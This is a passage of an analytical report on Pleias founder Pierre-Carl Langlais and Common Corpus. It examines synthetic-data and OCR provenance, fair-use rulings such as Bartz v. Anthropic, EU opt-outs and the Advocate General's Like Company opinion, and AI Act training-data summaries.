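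### Text written by other models

In his post, Willison also questions the synthetic data that Pleias used for its first models. If the models that generated it were trained on unlicensed work, he wrote, this "could be seen as a form of copyright laundering". A developer could benefit from protected books that another company had copied, without copying them directly.

Pleias says it used "models allowing for outputs reuse". That addresses the terms set by the models' makers, but a maker cannot give permission on behalf of a novelist whose book it copied. In his slides, under a heading that ends in a question mark, Langlais also suggests that text from a well-designed process "would be public domain by default (no author)". This concerns who owns the new text, but does not establish that the generating model was trained lawfully or that its output is free of passages from protected works.

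SYNTH also raises a licensing difficulty because its generators worked from Wikipedia passages. Copyright does not protect facts, so text that takes only the facts from an article is not bound by Wikipedia's licence. A close paraphrase might still be an adaptation, which would require attribution and the same licence.

Other teams have stricter rules. The Common Pile team avoids text generated by language models because it is legally unsettled what licence such text can have. GPT-NL allows models to translate or rephrase material from traceable sources, but not to write new text on a topic from a prompt alone. SYNTH falls between what GPT-NL allows and what it forbids, because its models worked from known passages but also wrote new questions and reasoning.

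Models have also altered some of the historical text in Common Corpus. Pleias corrects errors in scanned pages with OCRonos, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it trained further. Langlais and colleagues say that OCRonos is usually faithful to the original, but that on badly damaged pages it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool". Stasenko and Langlais also describe a process that removes or rewrites harmful passages. The document-level fields listed in the paper don't record these changes, so a reader may see a public-domain label and a date from the 1790s without knowing that a modern model wrote some of the words. The reader can compare the text with the original scan if the identifier links to it, but nobody could do that by hand for millions of documents.

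### What provenance cannot show

A document can have an accurate record and still be nearly unreadable. In one example from Langlais and colleagues, a French newspaper article from January 1793, their software did not recognise 41% of the seven-word sequences as French. The French National Library had estimated that 85% of the words in the whole document were correct.

The record does not guarantee privacy either. The team's tool for finding personal information initially detected only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, and extra rules raised this to 85%. The tool replaces the personal details it finds in the corpus with realistic but invented ones.

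The AI Alliance, an industry group to which Pleias belongs, goes further than the evidence allows when it calls open data "imperative for building safe and auditable models" in *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training*. Open data makes audits easier, but it does not make a model safe or its answers accurate. The models Pleias tested still gave some harmful answers, and the largest SYNTH model got facts wrong even about subjects covered in its training.

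## What is his position on fair use, opt-outs and EU training-data summaries?

Langlais is not known to have taken a side on whether training on copyrighted text is fair use. He and his co-authors want a corpus that anyone can legally publish, whatever the courts decide. In 2026 he criticised the EU's approach to opt-out tools but did not reject opt-outs. He is not known to have commented on the EU's template for training-data summaries, but Pleias claimed in December 2024 to have released "the first fully EU AI Act compliant models", eight months before the relevant duties applied.

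### Fair use

In the Common Corpus paper, Langlais and colleagues note that developers have relied on fair use, claiming that training transforms the original works, and that legal challenges to this are increasing. They neither endorse nor reject the developers' argument. They want to make it legal to release a model's training text "even without the provision of fair use".

This aim concerns publishing text, which is legally separate from training on it. A court could allow a developer to copy a novel onto its own machines for training but forbid it from publishing a training corpus that gives the novel to everyone who downloads it. Freely reusable text would therefore remain valuable to Langlais even if every court accepted training as fair use.

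Two rulings by federal judges in San Francisco in June 2025 illustrate the difference. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over the use of their books to train the company's Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, and that Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

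Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta, a similar case brought by thirteen authors. He also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors presented too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing text.

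Neither ruling binds other courts, and the two judges disagreed about market harm. Bartz weakens the case for open data if a developer only wants to train a model, because the developer could buy and scan books instead. It does not help anyone who wants to publish a corpus, since Alsup's reasoning about the scans relied partly on Anthropic not sharing them. The ruling also gives developers a reason to document provenance, because Alsup treated bought and pirated copies differently.

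### Licensing deals

In his April 2024 talk, Langlais discussed the prospect that developers will need licences if courts reject fair use. According to Open Future's account, he expected lawsuits such as the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft to push AI companies into deals with rightsholders, such as Reddit's with Google. The account's warning that only the largest companies can afford these deals is in Open Future's words and may not match exactly what Langlais said.

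The Anthropic settlement supports the warning, since few companies could pay $1.5 billion, and the payment covered only past conduct. Stricter copyright rules could protect authors but leave AI development to a handful of firms. They would also increase demand for Pleias's rights-cleared data, so the warning is against the company's commercial interest.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), the licensing organisation's points for a European Commission consultation, proposes as an alternative a levy to finance a general fund for open information, without giving individual rightsholders a right to payment. Small developers would then not have to negotiate with each publisher, but their costs would depend on who had to pay the levy and how much.

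### His earlier work on text mining

According to his GRIPIC CV, Langlais joined SavoirsCom1, a French collective that defends knowledge as a commons, in 2012. He represented it at a hearing of the culture ministry's copyright council and at another in the French Senate.

In 2014, Langlais published on his research blog a text-mining clause from the publisher Elsevier's contract with French institutions. The chemist Peter Murray-Rust discussed it in *Elsevier's French TDM licence conditions* (2014). Murray-Rust first read the clause as allowing researchers to mine articles only through Elsevier's own interface. A reader pointed out that the word "notamment" made the interface one permitted method among others.

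Langlais joked in the discussion that nobody was supposed to read even snippets of the contract. He also objected to the wider deal, under which France would pay Elsevier €172 million. He thought the deal would delay any ambitious policy on open access (free public access to research) by another five years.

The 2018 book chapter listed under his name has the same title as *Les robots sont-ils des lecteurs comme les autres ?*, a study of how campaigns for text-mining exceptions developed. According to the study's abstract, existing exceptions in the United States, Japan and Canada already covered mining, so the right to mine had in practice become an extension of the right to read. European researchers needed new legislation because copying even lawfully obtained sources for a research project was "very likely illegal" without the rightsholders' agreement. The abstract describes France's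 exception as a partly failed attempt.

The CV and the blog exchange show that Langlais has campaigned for wider access to knowledge and objected to a publisher's secrecy. They concern researchers, often working with articles their universities had already paid for, so they do not show whether he thinks commercial AI developers should have the same freedom.

### Opt-outs

In June 2026, Langlais commented on opt-outs in posts about the EU's interest in tools from RSL Media. He complained that the EU was favouring one provider, though an aggregator's headline wrongly made the posts sound like a rejection of opt-outs. His objection is reasonable even for someone who supports opt-outs, because an official endorsement could give RSL Media's format an advantage over its competitors.

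Opt-outs are also hard for developers to follow. There is no agreed format, and Creative Commons notes that developers struggle to determine a work's copyright status. It also says AI companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, a website's file of instructions to crawlers. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. A public registry might also address Langlais's complaint if it accepted opt-outs made with any provider's tools.

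Langlais and colleagues present opt-outs mainly as a response to commercial exploitation. They add that restrictions aimed at AI companies also hinder search engines and research projects that collect content at scale. They endorse a recommendation to "follow and record preference signals", and cite the source addresses and licences in Common Corpus as evidence that they do so. But a licence states what an owner permits and does not record a refusal. This matters little for openly licensed text, which developers can use without the Article 4 exception, but it would matter if anyone combined Common Corpus with a web crawl, as the paper allows.

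### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over the alleged use of its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, published his opinion.

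According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considers the two questions about training inadmissible. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thinks that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use covered by the publishers' special right. For completeness, he nevertheless gave his view that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

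That permission has limits. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises Szpunar's conditions for relying on Article 4:

- **Lawful access:** Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection.
- **Opt-outs:** Developers must respect machine-readable refusals. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google's own opt-out setting as valid methods. A refusal in a website's terms of use may also count if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

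Under Szpunar's view on terms of use, developers could have to exclude much more text than earlier measurements suggest. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate for C4, a widely used web dataset, in which terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text, while sites fully blocked crawlers from only 5%. Fan and colleagues found that respecting opt-outs reduces general ability only slightly, but their experiment removed only sites that blocked crawlers. The finding might not hold if developers also had to exclude sites that refuse in their terms of use. The share of text they would lose is uncertain because not every restriction on crawling is a valid opt-out under Article 4.

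Technical standards for opt-outs are improving. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not cover chatbots that retrieve pages while answering a question.

Szpunar's opinion is not binding, and the judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled. They often follow an Advocate General's advice. If they do so here, they will decline to answer the training questions, and his broad reading of the exception will have no legal force. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

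National courts have disagreed too. Slides by Maurel (2026), Langlais's co-author on the 2014 report, include a law firm's summary of a Munich ruling in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI. By this account, the court accepted that the exception could cover collecting and preparing data, but excluded training that leaves a lasting copy of a work in the model. According to the slides, an English court reasoned differently in Getty Images v. Stability AI.

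If Szpunar's reading prevails, developers won't need Common Corpus to train lawfully in Europe, and Pleias's precaution against legal change will be less useful. Langlais's argument for publishable data would still hold, since Article 4 does not cover publishing the copied works. Creative Commons wants the EU to address part of this problem by clarifying Article 3 so that researchers can share the datasets they mine and others can repeat their work. This would help public research more than a company like Pleias.

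### What a training-data summary reveals

Authors can only enforce an opt-out if they can find out whether a developer ignored it. Cornelißen writes that Szpunar points to the AI Act's training-data summaries as a way to check. The Commission published the template for these summaries in July 2025. A provider has to describe several aspects of its data:

- The approximate amount of text, images and other material, in broad ranges, with details such as languages.
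- The names of large public datasets, and whether it used commercially licensed or other private data.
- The websites from which it collected the most content. Large providers list the top 10% of domain names by volume, while smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- Any user data or synthetic data, and the models that generated the synthetic data where applicable.
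- The measures it took to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The domain of a small publisher such as Like Company might fall below the cut-off for listing, and even when a domain is listed, the training-data summary does not show which articles the provider copied. The summary is more useful for showing what kinds of text a model was trained on than for proving that a developer infringed copyright.

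In several respects, Langlais and colleagues already publish more about Common Corpus than the EU template requires, including exact token counts and the sources in each collection. A summary for the first Pleias models would also have to cover the synthetic text the company added to the corpus.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to new general-purpose models on the EU market. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

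### Was Pleias the first to comply?

In December 2024, Pleias called its models the first to be fully compliant. It could not yet have met the final requirements for a training-data summary because the template did not exist, and the duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Its claim of full compliance was therefore a prediction, and being first meant little before anyone had to comply. The company could reasonably have said that its data would make compliance easier.

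It is also unclear whether the duties cover these models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated the use of more than 10²³ computing operations in training as a rough sign that a language model is general-purpose. Langlais and colleagues report training their 1.2-billion-parameter model for 23,040 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Even at the chips' peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to roughly 8 × 10²² operations, below the threshold. Their 350-million-parameter model needed only 2,944 hours. The Pleias 1.0 family also includes a 3-billion-parameter model, which may be above or below the threshold.

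The threshold is only a guide, but if the smaller models fall outside these duties, their compliance is little evidence of the merits of open data. The paper also claims more broadly that Common Corpus shows development is possible "in compliance with even the strictest AI regulations", but clean data helps a provider comply with copyright law without by itself fulfilling the AI Act's two duties. In 2025, Pleias signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to further copyright measures. This shows that Pleias intends to follow the rules, but not that a particular model complied in 2024.

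### Who has to prove that a work was used?

Rightsholders rarely have access to training data, so Like Company's difficulty in showing that Google had trained on its articles is common. Under a French bill named after Senator Laure Darcos, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if there were signs making this plausible, and the provider would have to prove otherwise.

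Langlais is not known to have commented on the bill, which would favour developers with detailed records, since they could search their corpus for the disputed work. A complete record might let Pleias rebut a false accusation quickly, but the missing and vague labels in Common Corpus would make some accusations harder to rebut. Developers who train on web crawls could also search their text if they had kept it, but they would often find the disputed work there.

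### Would open-only training strengthen copyright holders?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has raised the concern that training only on open datasets may strengthen copyright holders and established AI companies. If people came to expect responsible developers to use only open or licensed text, small developers would be limited to the open text, while rich companies could buy licenses to the rest. Rightsholders could also cite Common Corpus as evidence that developers do not need to copy protected works.

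Langlais shares the worry about rich companies, as his warning about licensing deals shows. His paper also allows developers to combine Common Corpus with other datasets, so it does not require everyone to use only open text. But its title calls the corpus "ethical data", which encourages readers to see other training data as unethical.

In the paper, Langlais and colleagues also draw a stricter conclusion from the Initiative's definition of open-source AI than it supports. They quote its principle that people should be able to use a system for "any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and conclude that developers must train such models on data free from copyright or other legal limits. The 2024 definition instead allows developers to use data they cannot legally share, provided they describe it in detail. The Initiative's concern is a good reason not to turn Langlais's approach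 into a general rule, but a weak objection to building open datasets, since small developers would have even less to train on without them.

### Is disclosure workable, and would it settle anything?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, opposed a more demanding disclosure duty in California's bill AB 412, which would require developers to document the registered copyrighted works they used and answer rightsholders' enquiries. The EFF argued that small developers could not do this because no usable database matches the text they collect to registered works and their owners. The duty might entrench large companies, which could better afford to try.

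The objection is convincing for web crawls. Software can easily record the address of each page, but it cannot reliably establish who owns every article, comment and quotation on it. Common Corpus shows that developers can keep much better records when they collect from libraries and catalogues. But its licence labels have gaps, so Pleias would also find it difficult to meet a duty to identify every work. The EU template avoids most of this burden by requiring developers to list their main sources, but this gives individual authors less information.

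Disclosure also does not settle whether the use was lawful. An American author who learned that a company had trained on a purchased copy of her novel would still face the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria over market harm. In Europe, she would need to know whether she had validly opted out before the company copied the book. But in Bartz, the origin of the copies determined part of the outcome, and in the Like Company case, the lack of evidence about training was one reason Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions.
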